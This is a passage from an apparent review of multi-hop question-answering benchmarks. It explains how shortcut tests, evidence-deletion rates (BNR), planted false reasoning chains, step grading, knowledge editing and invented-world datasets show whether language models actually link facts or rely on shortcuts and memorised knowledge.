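Every shortcut works much worse on MuSiQue. The strangest result is in the fourth row, where a model that never saw the question got half the points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It also identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0 on that dataset, 67.6 on HotpotQA and zero on MuSiQue. The supporting paragraphs in the first two datasets must therefore differ from the distractors in some way unrelated to the question.

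MuSiQue's lower DiRe score is less impressive next to the scores of ordinary models. The same model design, given all the text, scored 74.9 on HotpotQA, 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. The DiRe score is therefore 92% of the ordinary score on HotpotQA and 80% on the other two. By this rough measure, the models of 2021 got about as large a share of their MuSiQue points from questions that don't require linking facts as they did on 2WikiMultiHopQA. MuSiQue's advantage is that people score 40 points above the DiRe score there, compared with 16 on HotpotQA and 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so a model that links facts has more room to stand out.

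The score also depends on the model. HotpotQA's DiRe score was 59.8 with XLNet and 68.8 here, on the same questions. A benchmark's DiRe score therefore shows how well one model can do without linking, and a better model might score higher.

Pairing each question with an unanswerable twin helps most. A model gets credit only if it recognises which version can be answered, and on the test set this cut the one-paragraph model's score from 35.7 to 2.3 and the best linking model's from 52.3 to 34.8. One of the researchers checked 50 of these labels by hand and agreed with 45, so some twins may be mislabelled. Many researchers test only on the answerable questions, as in *Compositional Self-Improvement*.

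### Which steps matter

To find out which steps make the difference, the builders made new versions of the benchmark with one step left out or changed:

| Version | One paragraph | Paragraphs only | Reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the masking filter (step 3) | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With a random split (step 5) | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
| With distractors from all of Wikipedia (step 6) | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |

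Reading all the paragraphs instead of one raised the score by 1.4 points without the filter and by 10.3 points with it. Crowd workers had not written questions for the unfiltered version, so a language model worded them, which may account for part of the difference between the two gains.

Splitting the questions at random weakened the benchmark more than any other change. With that split, a model that never saw the question scored 69.5, which it can only have done by memorising. MuSiQue's questions share only 4,132 distinct final answers, with about six questions per answer, and they also share supporting paragraphs. A random split puts many of the same paragraphs and answers into both training and testing, so a model can learn which answer goes with which paragraph. The careful split prevents this for a model trained on MuSiQue, but not for a general-purpose language model, which has almost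 certainly already read the same Wikipedia articles.

Taking the distractors from the pool of supporting paragraphs also helped. The model without the question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, and an F1 of zero when they came from the pool.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The masking condition is guaranteed to hold only for the model M that the builders used. When they repeated the filter on the finished development set with newly trained models, 87.7% of the head questions and 79.0% of the tail questions passed. About one tail question in five therefore failed the filter it had originally passed, even with models of the same kind. The share of failures would probably be larger with a stronger M, given what Tao and colleagues found when they removed hops in 2026.

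The filter also uses different paragraphs from the finished benchmark. It tests each tail question with nine distractors chosen to match that question alone. The benchmark chooses distractors using the words of all the hops together, so fewer of them may closely match any one hop. The last hop can therefore be harder in the filter's test than in the benchmark.

People who read the questions find fewer shortcuts than models do. For *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (2024), a student with a master's degree in computer science checked 100 random questions from a set made from MuSiQue and judged that keyword matching was enough to answer 9% of them. A reader checking for keyword matches can miss other shortcuts, such as guessing from the type of answer, and won't notice when a model already knows a fact.

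The biggest gap in the guarantee is that a model may already know the facts. The second line of the masking condition is supposed to prevent this, but the builders applied it only to head questions, partly for simplicity. The last hop is never a head, so a model may know its answer from training. The earlier hops passed the test only because Longformer failed them in 2021. A current model almost certainly knows that Sam Nujoma was the first president of Namibia, and probably also knows who succeeded him. If it knows both, it needs none of the 20 paragraphs.

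Filtering by failure can also keep defective questions, because models fail on those too. In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) found a MuSiQue question about the spouse of the author of *Queen of the Elephants*. The first paragraph gives the author, Mark Shand, but the paragraph meant to show that he married Clio Goldsmith describes her career and family without mentioning him. A solver has to know about the marriage already or guess. The builders' first step removes questions that no model can answer, but it can't catch one like this if a model guesses the right name.

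### Adding a step that changes the answer

To stop models from copying a likely-looking phrase out of the text, Schnitzler and colleagues took two-hop questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and added a step of arithmetic, common sense or symbol handling, so that the final answer appears nowhere in the paragraphs. One original question asks for the birth date of Louis XIV's father. The father is Louis XIII, born on 27 September 1601. The new question asks for the date three weeks later, 18 October 1601. Other questions ask, for example, for the first letter of a person's first name.

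A program made 4,487 questions from 97 templates. Ten people checked a sample of 1,408, corrected many, and kept 1,118. People who answered 150 of the final questions scored 84.3% by exact match. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of 2024, reached 73.3% when it was given two worked examples and wrote out its reasoning.

The researchers also gave the models the separate parts of each question. GPT-4 answered every part correctly for only 38.7% of the questions. For another 28.7%, it got the original two-hop question right but at least one of its two hops wrong, which the researchers count as a shortcut. Scoring was by exact match, so some answers marked wrong may be correct but worded differently, as in Tang and colleagues' similar test on HotpotQA. GPT-4's results come from only 150 questions.

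The new step stops a model from copying the answer, but it leaves the first two hops unchanged. A model that finds the right birth date by a shortcut can add three weeks to it as easily as one that identified the father first. If each step succeeds with probability p and the shortcut with probability r, the extra step lowers the intended route's chance of success from p² to p³ and the shortcut's from r to r × p. Both fall by the same proportion, so whichever route was better before is still better.

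## Do current models use every hop?

The shortcut tests described so far mostly used models from 2019 to 2021 trained on the benchmark itself. General-purpose models now score much higher. On 790 MuSiQue questions, three models from 2026 averaged 87% when given all the paragraphs. That would be good evidence of linking if the models needed all of those paragraphs. In September 2026, Tao and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University tested whether they did by deleting the evidence for one hop at a time and asking the question again.

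### Measuring how often a hop matters

Their measure is the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). It covers only the questions that a model answers correctly with the full text, since a model can't lose an answer it never had. For each of these questions, they work out the share of hops whose removal makes the model fail, then average the shares:

BNR = (1/|I⁺|) Σᵢ [ (1/|Hᵢ|) Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ) ]

I⁺ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with the full text, and Hᵢ is the set of hops in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 if it fails.

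Suppose a model gets these results on three questions from earlier sections:

| Question | Hops | With all the text | Deletions that make it fail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the founder of Versus die? | 2 | Right | Only the paragraph on Versace | 1/2 |
| What is the currency where Billy Giles died? | 3 | Right | Only the paragraph on Giles | 1/3 |
| Who succeeded the first president of Namibia? | 2 | Wrong | Not counted | – |

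The BNR is (1/2 + 1/3) / 2, or about 42%. BNR averages within each question first, so a four-hop question counts no more than a two-hop one.

A model that links no hops and always jumps to the last one would still have a BNR of about 41% on the 790 MuSiQue questions. It needs the paragraph with the answer, so it fails after one deletion in two on a two-hop question, one in three on a three-hop question and one in four on a four-hop question. Of these questions, 430 have two hops, 244 have three and 116 have four.

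### The rates on three benchmarks

Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on the MuSiQue questions and on 300 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. As a control, they also deleted a similar amount of background text, to see whether the models failed simply because text was missing. These are the averages for the three models, in percent:

| Measure | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
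|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all the text | 87.4 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| Accuracy with one hop's evidence removed | 65.4 | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| Accuracy with background removed | 87.3 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| BNR | 27.4 | 16.6 | 17.0 |

Deleting background text made almost no difference overall. On MuSiQue, the models then missed 2% to 3% of the questions they had answered correctly with the full text, so a small part of the 27.4% is due to chance or a general sensitivity to missing text.

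The MuSiQue rate is well below the 41% for a model that uses only the last hop, so the three models must often have answered correctly after the researchers deleted the paragraph meant to supply the answer. HotpotQA's rate is lower still, at 16.6%. Its questions have two supporting paragraphs, so the models must have kept the right answer through both deletions on at least two thirds of the questions they had answered correctly.

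Part of the explanation for the HotpotQA result is that Tao and colleagues deleted only the supporting sentences and left the rest of the paragraph, which may contain other clues. HotpotQA also has comparison questions, where a model can guess between two names. On MuSiQue they deleted the whole paragraph, and few questions offer a choice of two answers, so memory is a more likely explanation there.

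### What a low rate leaves open

Like the DiRe score, the BNR can mislead when a model has memorized a deleted fact and doesn't need its paragraph. If the paragraph on Sam Nujoma is missing, for example, a model can recall that he was Namibia's first president and look for his successor in the remaining text. The model has still linked two facts, but the BNR counts the first hop as unnecessary, as it does when a model takes the shortcut in the bonobo question. A low rate therefore does not prove that a model skipped the link.

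The difference hardly matters for judging a benchmark, because in both cases a correct answer doesn't show that the model combined the supplied facts. But it matters a great deal for judging a model, because a model that knows more will tend to have a lower BNR on questions about real people and places, even if it is better at linking facts. Tao and colleagues did not measure BNR for the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5, and on MuSiQue it could well be below 27%.

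### Planting false chains

Weak distractors let a model skip a hop, so *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) adds complete reasoning chains that lead to a wrong answer.

Tests of whether language models had inherited the weaknesses of older systems gave mixed results. Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, answered at least one part of a HotpotQA question wrongly in about a fifth of the cases where it got the whole question right. For the systems Tang and colleagues tested, the share was 38% to 49%. Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, which had lowered older systems' scores by up to 16 points, had no effect on Llama-2 or Mixtral. Those paragraphs described a company that nothing else in the text connected to the question.

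The new method produces fakes that do connect. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The real chain leads from the team to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and from there to its number of seats. The false chain took three steps:

1. A program found a detail in the first part of the question that it could change, and replaced "home" games with "playoff" games.
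2. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph in which the team plays its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena.
3. GPT-4 wrote another paragraph, which gives Maple Leaf Arena room for 4,500 spectators.

Only the word "playoff" rules out the false arena. This example nearly has two right answers, since a hockey team normally plays some of its playoff games at home. Bhuiya and colleagues read all 132 questions in which the program had changed an ordinary word and discarded 13 because a fake paragraph contradicted the real text. They also checked 100 of the 547 questions in which it had changed a name and found no contradictions. The people they tested had no trouble finding the right answers.

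The models did have trouble. The table gives F1 scores on the same questions with and without the fake paragraphs. The last two columns compare fakes that form a complete chain with fakes taken from different chains, which do not lead from one to the next:

| Model | Without fakes | With fakes | Points lost, complete chain | Points lost, unconnected fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 |
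| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 | 18 | 23 |

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, lost 14 points when the text included four fake paragraphs. Fake paragraphs that formed a complete chain lowered scores more than unconnected ones for three of the four language models in the table, but the difference was small except for Llama-2-13B. Most of the loss came from the fakes' close resemblance to the real paragraphs, which can mislead a model even if it doesn't follow a chain.

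Two years later, Tao and colleagues ran their deletion test on 300 of these questions and on 300 from FalseCoTQA, a benchmark that Serbanescu and colleagues published in 2025. FalseCoTQA adds false chains to questions from MuSiQue and other sources, and the sample came from its MuSiQue part. The false chains stayed in the text throughout:

| Benchmark | All the text | One hop's evidence removed | Background removed | BNR |
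|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains | 87.8 | 44.8 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 36.3 | 59.9 | 43.5 |

The 2026 models scored 87.8% despite the false chains of 2024, so these chains no longer make the questions hard. They do seem to make the evidence matter more, since the BNR is almost three times that of ordinary HotpotQA. When a real paragraph is missing, a model can now follow a false chain to a wrong answer. But some of the increase probably comes from the two samples containing different questions. Bhuiya and colleagues used only bridge questions and left out comparison questions, where a guess is often right.

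FalseCoTQA is much harder, but its BNR is slightly lower. Tao and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy shows only that a test is harder, and that noise can make a test harder without making any hop more necessary. In both benchmarks, more than half of the deletions left the models' answers correct.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) combines false chains with invented entities, so a model cannot answer from memory. The false chains diverge from the true chain at different hops, so checking only the first or only the last hop is not enough. Language models did substantially worse on these questions than on standard datasets. This shows that the questions are harder, but a deletion test would still be needed to show whether each hop matters.

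### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues used the same two ingredients in their own benchmark, REALHOP, and then ran the deletion test on it. They rebuilt existing questions rather than writing new ones, so they could compare each question with its original. In their illustration, a solver has to find the museum that displays a manuscript by a certain man's son:

1. **Invented names.** A language model replaces the people, works and places in the chain. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, and his son's manuscript becomes *Winter Letters*, on display at Harbor Museum. The original passages stay in the text as background.
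2. **Split relations.** For at least half the hops, always including the last, the model divides the fact in two. One sentence lists *Winter Letters* as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another gives Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. Neither is enough alone.
3. **Complete rival paths.** Every hop gets at least one path that breaks the question's conditions there but continues to a different answer. Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. A solver who ignores the word "son" now has two museums to choose from.
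4. **Insertion and checks.** A model writes the new facts into existing passages. Programs and a language model then check that the facts are in place, that the names match, and that no rival path gives a second right answer.

In the notation used for the Versus question, the third step ensures that the set A of possible second-hop answers has more than one member. MuSiQue used filtering for the same purpose. Tao and colleagues fixed their 790 questions before running any deletions, so they did not select questions for a high BNR. Two people then checked a sample of 100 questions, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. In the other two, a pronoun referred to the wrong person.

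The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The three models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, so the rate is based on several hundred correct answers per model. The models still answered about nine in ten of those questions correctly after the researchers deleted background text, but only about one in 17 after they deleted a hop's evidence. Between 64% and 70% of the wrong answers exactly matched the end point of a rival path.

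Older models did far worse. GPT-4o scored 62.6% on the original questions and 17.8% on the rebuilt versions. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, fell from 79.3% to 31.5%.

### Which part of the rebuilding matters

To separate the effects, the researchers made partial versions of 80 questions and removed seven with defective originals. They tried two kinds of rival path. A strict path breaks only at the hop under test. If that hop is authorship, for example, Evan's son might have translated another manuscript instead of writing it. A flexible path can also break later, for example with a manuscript that he did write but that a museum stores instead of displaying. The older group in this table has six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1:

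| Version | Accuracy, older models | Accuracy, 2026 models | BNR, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split relations | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| Same, with flexible rival paths | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Same, with strict rival paths | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Same, with both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The second row shows how much of the old result came from memory. Inventing the names and splitting the relations more than doubled the BNR and lowered the 2026 models' accuracy by only two points. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of those two changes, but the invented names probably account for most of the increase in BNR, since a model can't recall facts about an invented museum.

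A BNR of 57.9% still leaves plenty of room for shortcuts. When the answer is an invented name, deleting the last hop's paragraph should nearly always make the model fail, and that alone would give a BNR of about 41% on these 73 questions. To reach 57.9%, deleting an earlier hop needs to cause failure only about 29% of the time. The same calculation for the last row gives about 85%. The earlier hops, which a shortcut skips, therefore became necessary mostly because of the rival paths.

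Accuracy and BNR did not change together. The rival paths lowered accuracy by about 39 points for the older models and about 10 for the 2026 models, so a benchmark maker looking only at the current models' scores might conclude that the paths had little effect.

### Long documents

Tao and colleagues also applied their method to 216 questions from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice benchmark about long documents. Here they kept only the style of the original question. They invented a chain of facts with its rivals and scattered the sentences through texts of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Sixteen models answered, each at its highest reasoning setting. With the same multiple-choice format, the gap between the best and worst model grew from 13.9 points on the original questions to 59.2 on the new ones. These six models show the pattern:

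| Model | Original questions | New questions, multiple choice | New questions, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 94.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1 | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 | 38.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5 | 35.2 | 26.4 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash led on the original questions and came 12th of 16 on the new ones with open answers. Claude Opus 5 scored higher on the new questions than on the originals, so the new questions are not harder for every model, but they produce larger score differences between models.

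The original questions also depended less on any particular passage than the new ones. When the researchers deleted a random fifth of the text, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.3 points on the 216 original questions and by 11.4 to 23.8 points on the new ones. In a separate sample of LongBench v2 questions, they deleted three different random fifths in turn. If each answer depended on a single spot in the text, about 51% (0.8³) of the correct answers would survive all three deletions, but 75% to 82% did.

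The reason the models differ on the new questions is less clear. A model can fail because it cannot link the facts or because it never finds one of them in half a million tokens. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that the accuracy of five models on sets of 18 documents fell to the level of the fact in the worst position in the text. Telling a model where to look raised its accuracy in those positions by up to 11.5%. Failing to find a fact therefore probably explains part of the 59-point spread, especially in the longest texts.

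### What a high rate leaves open

On the new long-document questions, the three audited models had a BNR between 96.5% and 98.1%, but they answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly. A high BNR with low accuracy needs careful interpretation, because even guessing can produce a high BNR.

Suppose a solver picks at random among four museums named in the text, so it is right 25% of the time. If one hop's evidence is then deleted from the questions it guessed correctly, the result depends on which hop is removed. Deleting the last hop removes the right museum from the text, so the solver always fails. Deleting the first hop makes it guess again, and it fails 75% of the time. Its BNR on two-hop questions is therefore (100% + 75%) / 2 = 87.5%, even though it never links the hops. Tao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside BNR. On rebuilt MuSiQue, accuracy is far too high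 for guessing to explain. On the long documents, accuracy alone doesn't rule out guessing, but the BNR is higher than guessing among four answers would produce.

Even a high rate with high accuracy doesn't show how a model reasoned. A solver could start from the museums and work backwards, rejecting the one whose manuscript is by a nephew. That would use all the evidence, but in a different order than the benchmark's makers planned. Tao and colleagues say the BNR measures whether an answer survives deletion, not whether the model used the hop internally.

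Researchers have to look inside a model to tell whether it uses every hop. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such work, describes experiments in which a model that linked two facts without writing anything down formed an internal representation of the bridge entity. The model didn't form this representation on questions with a shortcut.

### Grading the steps

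Another approach is to ask for the intermediate answers and mark each one. This can catch right answers reached through a wrong step, which deletion misses. According to *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), Ishii and colleagues found in 2024 that such answers made up a non-trivial share of correct answers on standard multi-hop benchmarks. *Evaluating LLMs’ Inherent Multi-hop Reasoning Ability* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 36.3% of GPT-4's reasoning chains were right on passages with altered facts.

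Grading the steps requires a correct chain to compare them with, and benchmarks don't always have one. Kwon and colleagues had a language model turn the supporting paragraphs into entity-relation-entity triples and search them for a path to the recorded answer. It found no path for 3.1% of HotpotQA's validation questions, 7.2% of 2WikiMultiHopQA's and 14.2% of MuSiQue's. The model may have missed some paths, but a question without a documented path will also make a BNR look low, because deleting a supporting paragraph may change nothing if the paragraphs never contained the link.

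They then tested whether checking steps as a model writes them improves its answers. Five small models of 4 to 14 billion parameters averaged 76.7% across the three benchmarks when they reasoned one step at a time. Asking each model to check its own steps lowered the average to 75.2%. A separate model, trained to compare each step with the passages and explain any error, raised accuracy by 8.8 points. The small models were therefore making mistakes in their steps that led to wrong answers, and they were poor at spotting those mistakes.

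Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built a benchmark specifically for grading steps. It has 967 four-hop questions, each with a recorded answer for every hop, and at least one hop involves arithmetic or counting. The questions come with four answer options and no documents. One question asks which party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-member committees one can form from seven candidates:

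1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw's country of citizenship is Ireland.
3. Seven candidates can form 35 different three-member committees.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933, is Fine Gael.

Ten students spent about 300 hours checking the questions but did not remove every shortcut. All four options for this question are Irish parties, so a solver can skip the steps involving Shaw and Ireland, work out the 35 and choose the party founded in 1933.

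Gu and colleagues gave models each hop separately, with the correct answers to the earlier hops filled in, and also the whole question. The figures are percentages correct:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, writing out its reasoning | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
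| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering directly | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing out its reasoning | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |

Models fail most often at the fourth step, with an average error rate of 28.3% even when they have the correct earlier answers. The rate rises to 33.0% when they must use their own earlier answers, so mistakes carried over from earlier steps explain about five percentage points. Most of the rest is explained by the difficulty of the last question, which is often harder than the earlier ones. Finding a party founded 35 years before 1968 takes a subtraction and a less familiar date, whereas naming the author of a famous play takes one fact. Gu and colleagues instead see the failures as a bottleneck in combining several facts.

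Scores on the whole question are also higher than expected from the step scores. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 71% of the whole questions right, but multiplying its four step scores gives about 66%. Lucky guesses among the four options could explain the gap, as could questions like the one about *Candida*, which a solver can answer without every step.

The most direct evidence on linking comes from questions where a model answered all four parts correctly when asked each one separately, so it had every fact it needed. On average, models got only about 60% of these full questions right when they answered directly, and about 82% when they wrote out their reasoning. The benefit of writing out the reasoning shrank as models got more parts wrong, and disappeared at three wrong parts.

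## How much of a score is recall from training?

Omanic's questions come without documents, so a model has to recall every fact it links. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue supply documents, but a model may be able to answer without them, because their paragraphs come from Wikipedia, which is in every large model's training data, and the questions and answers have been public for years.

### Three ways to remember an answer

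The answer to MuSiQue's question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. A model without documents could produce that name in three ways:

1. It recalls the question together with its answer, because its training text included a copy of MuSiQue.
2. It recalls a direct link between Namibia and Pohamba. Many pages call him Namibia's second president, so the model never has to identify Sam Nujoma.
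3. It recalls that Nujoma was the first president, recalls that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, and links the two facts.

A model can answer "Who succeeded Namibia's first president?" by recalling the question and its answer from training, by recalling a direct link between "Namibia's first president" and Hifikepunye Pohamba, or by linking the facts that Sam Nujoma was the first president and that Pohamba succeeded him. All three earn the same score, but only the last is multi-hop reasoning. One way to tell them apart is to alter the model so that it takes Nelson Mandela to be Namibia's first president. If it links the facts, it should now answer Thabo Mbeki, who succeeded Mandela in South Africa. If it relies on the stored question or the direct link, it would still answer Pohamba.

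Direct links seem to matter a lot when models answer without writing out their steps. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed such links.

### Scores without documents

In 2021, a model that saw only MuSiQue's questions had an F1 of 4.6. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, scores over 26 without documents.

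Leaked questions could explain some of that score, but models also do fairly well on questions they cannot have seen, as GPT-4o did on HopWeaver's. Gu and colleagues wrote 1,200 new questions in the style of MuSiQue, and four models from 2025 had F1 scores of 17 to 22 on them without documents. With ten documents that included all the supporting ones, the same models scored 66 to 88. The new questions may be harder or easier than MuSiQue's, so the comparison with Llama's 26 is rough, but it suggests that much of Llama's score could come from knowing the facts rather than from having seen the questions.

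A model might have found the remembered answers in the documents anyway, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't show that memory supplied about 20 points and the documents supplied the rest. To measure what recall adds, researchers need questions where recall can't help.

### Editing the text

One approach is to rewrite the documents. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MRKE*, started with 300 HotpotQA passages and changed them as follows:

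1. A language model replaced names and other key words, then translated the passage into Chinese and back to change the phrasing.
2. People checked the grammar and searched the web for a sample of the new passages, to make sure that the invented facts did not already appear there.
3. GPT-4 wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question about each passage, which made 900 questions.

In their example, a passage about Lionel Messi, Argentina's football captain, born in 1987, becomes a passage about Alice Brown, a basketball player born in 1997 who coaches Brazil's national team. The original question asks which Argentine captain was born in 1987, and the new one asks which Brazil coach was born in 1997.

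GPT-4 had an F1 of 82.2 on the original HotpotQA questions. On the edited passages it scored 67.7 for two hops, 61.5 for three and 48.7 for four. Wu and colleagues suggest that memory had inflated the original score. But GPT-4 wrote the new questions from scratch, so they may simply be harder. The edits also leave other shortcuts. For example, the passage about Alice Brown gives both her job and her birth year, so a solver still needs only one paragraph.

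Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CofCA*, expanded the benchmark and added newer models. To see which edits caused the drop, Wu and colleagues took another 300 HotpotQA passages and measured F1 after each stage, using only two-hop questions:

| Model | Original passages | Names and key words replaced | Then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |

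The paraphrasing was meant to change only the wording, but it lowered scores by another three or four points. This drop can't come from lost recall of the original facts unless the paraphrases introduced errors. Awkward text may explain it, and could explain some of the earlier drop too.

The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark used for comparison. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 68.5 on CofCA's two-hop questions, against 82.7 on HotpotQA and 72.4 on MuSiQue. Both of the latter benchmarks use Wikipedia, so memory alone probably doesn't explain why one gap is 14 points and the other is four. HotpotQA's weaker distractors probably explain part of the difference.

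### Editing the model

The test with Namibia and Mandela requires changing a fact the model has learned. Knowledge-editing methods do this by adjusting the model's weights until it gives a new answer about that fact. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark that tests whether the answers to multi-hop questions change along with the fact. It has one set of counterfactual edits and one of real changes over time, such as a new head of state. Each question has two to four hops, at least one of which depends on an edited fact.

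On the set of real changes, all the editing methods except ordinary fine-tuning got GPT-J, a small open model from 2021, to state the new facts almost perfectly, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell well below the unedited model's. Having the model write out its reasoning recovered much of the loss, so it could recall the new facts. Applying more edits at once, up to 3,000 on the counterfactual set, lowered accuracy further.

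A model may have kept the old answer because it was using a direct link all along, or because the edit was too shallow and changed how the model completes one sentence without changing the fact everywhere the model uses it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a design that helps to separate these explanations. It uses GPT-J again, with 240 two-hop questions where the edit affects the first hop and 359 where it affects the second. The model answers each hop separately, with the edited one reworded, and then the whole question. If it fails the reworded hop, the edit was too shallow. If it answers both hops correctly but fails the whole question, it either failed to link them or used an old direct link that survived the edit.

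Researchers still use MQuAKE, but often for purposes other than testing changes to a model's memory. In *MIRAGE* (2026), models including GPT-4o retrieve the changed facts from a collection of documents, which tests whether they follow new text when it conflicts with memory. This is easier to set up than changing the memory itself.

Scores from such work are also easy to misread because two papers use the name Hop-Acc for different measures. *PokeMQA* (2023), which introduced Hop-Acc, gives credit only if every step of the model's stated path matches the intended path. *MIRAGE* reports the share of individual hops that the model gets right. A model that got three hops of a four-hop question right would score 0 on *PokeMQA*'s measure and 75% on *MIRAGE*'s.

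### Facts newer than the model

Instead of changing facts, researchers can use events that happened after a model's training data ends. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, collected descriptions of 2024 events in the United States from Wikipedia and cut them into passages of 200 tokens. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two multiple-choice questions about every passage, for a total of more than 10,000. The researchers then tested three models with about 7 billion parameters, all trained on data from before 2024. With four options, guessing gives 25%:

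| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 27.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Further training on the event texts | 32.0 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| Retrieval of relevant passages | 65.4 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| Training on questions with answers | 81.3 | 83.2 | 88.4 |

The scores in the first row are close to chance, so the models knew little about these events. On QASC, an older set of science questions with eight options each, guessing gives 12.5%, but the same models scored 34% to 46% without documents.

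The last row is probably the weakest evidence of reasoning, although it looks like the strongest. The researchers trained the models on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested them on GPT-4's, and both sets came from the same passages. A model could have learned the answer to a test question from a similar training question, so this training may have reintroduced the kind of recall that using new events had removed.

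Retrieval avoids that problem, but each question comes from a single passage, so both of its facts are usually in the same place and a system can do well by finding that passage. The results show that the models could use new information, but they are weaker evidence that the models could join it across documents.

New facts also enter later training data, so any model trained in 2026 has probably read about the events of 2024. The 2023 benchmark ToolQA tried to avoid remembered answers by including mathematics problems that ChatGPT had got wrong. According to later work cited by Gu and colleagues, newer models may have memorized many of the answers to those problems.

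### Inventing a world

Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomWiki*, generate a new set of facts for every test. They argue that editing existing facts makes a collection of documents inconsistent. If someone moves Mozart's birth to 2025, for example, the article on Beethoven can no longer say that the two might have met in 1787. Their program instead creates a whole population:

1. It builds family trees and adds random friendships.
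2. It gives each person a name, a birth date that fits the family tree, a job and a hobby.
3. It writes a short article about each person from fixed templates, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."
4. It combines question templates into chains, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?"
5. A logic program searches the facts and returns every correct answer.

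The answer keys are therefore complete, unlike those that Talmor and Berant took from Freebase. Asking for a "nephew" also adds a hidden step, because the articles mention only close relations such as siblings and sons. The inference questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA have a similar hidden step.

The table shows GPT-4o's F1 on worlds of three sizes. It wrote out its reasoning each time:

| People in the world | All articles supplied | One search | Repeated searches |
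|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 14.1 | 38.7 |
| 500 | 41.0 | 7.3 | 37.4 |
| 5,000 | Too long to fit | 7.0 | 36.9 |

A single search worked only for one-step questions, and it had also struggled with chains in HotpotQA. Repeated searches held up much better as the world grew.

When they had all the articles or could search repeatedly, the models tested were nearly perfect on PhantomWiki's easiest questions, so these low scores don't mean that invented names confuse models. Scores fell as the chains got longer, in some cases to 15 steps or more. PhantomWiki is therefore useful for testing long chains, but it can't show how much of a HotpotQA score is recall, because its questions are very different from HotpotQA's and have no real counterparts.

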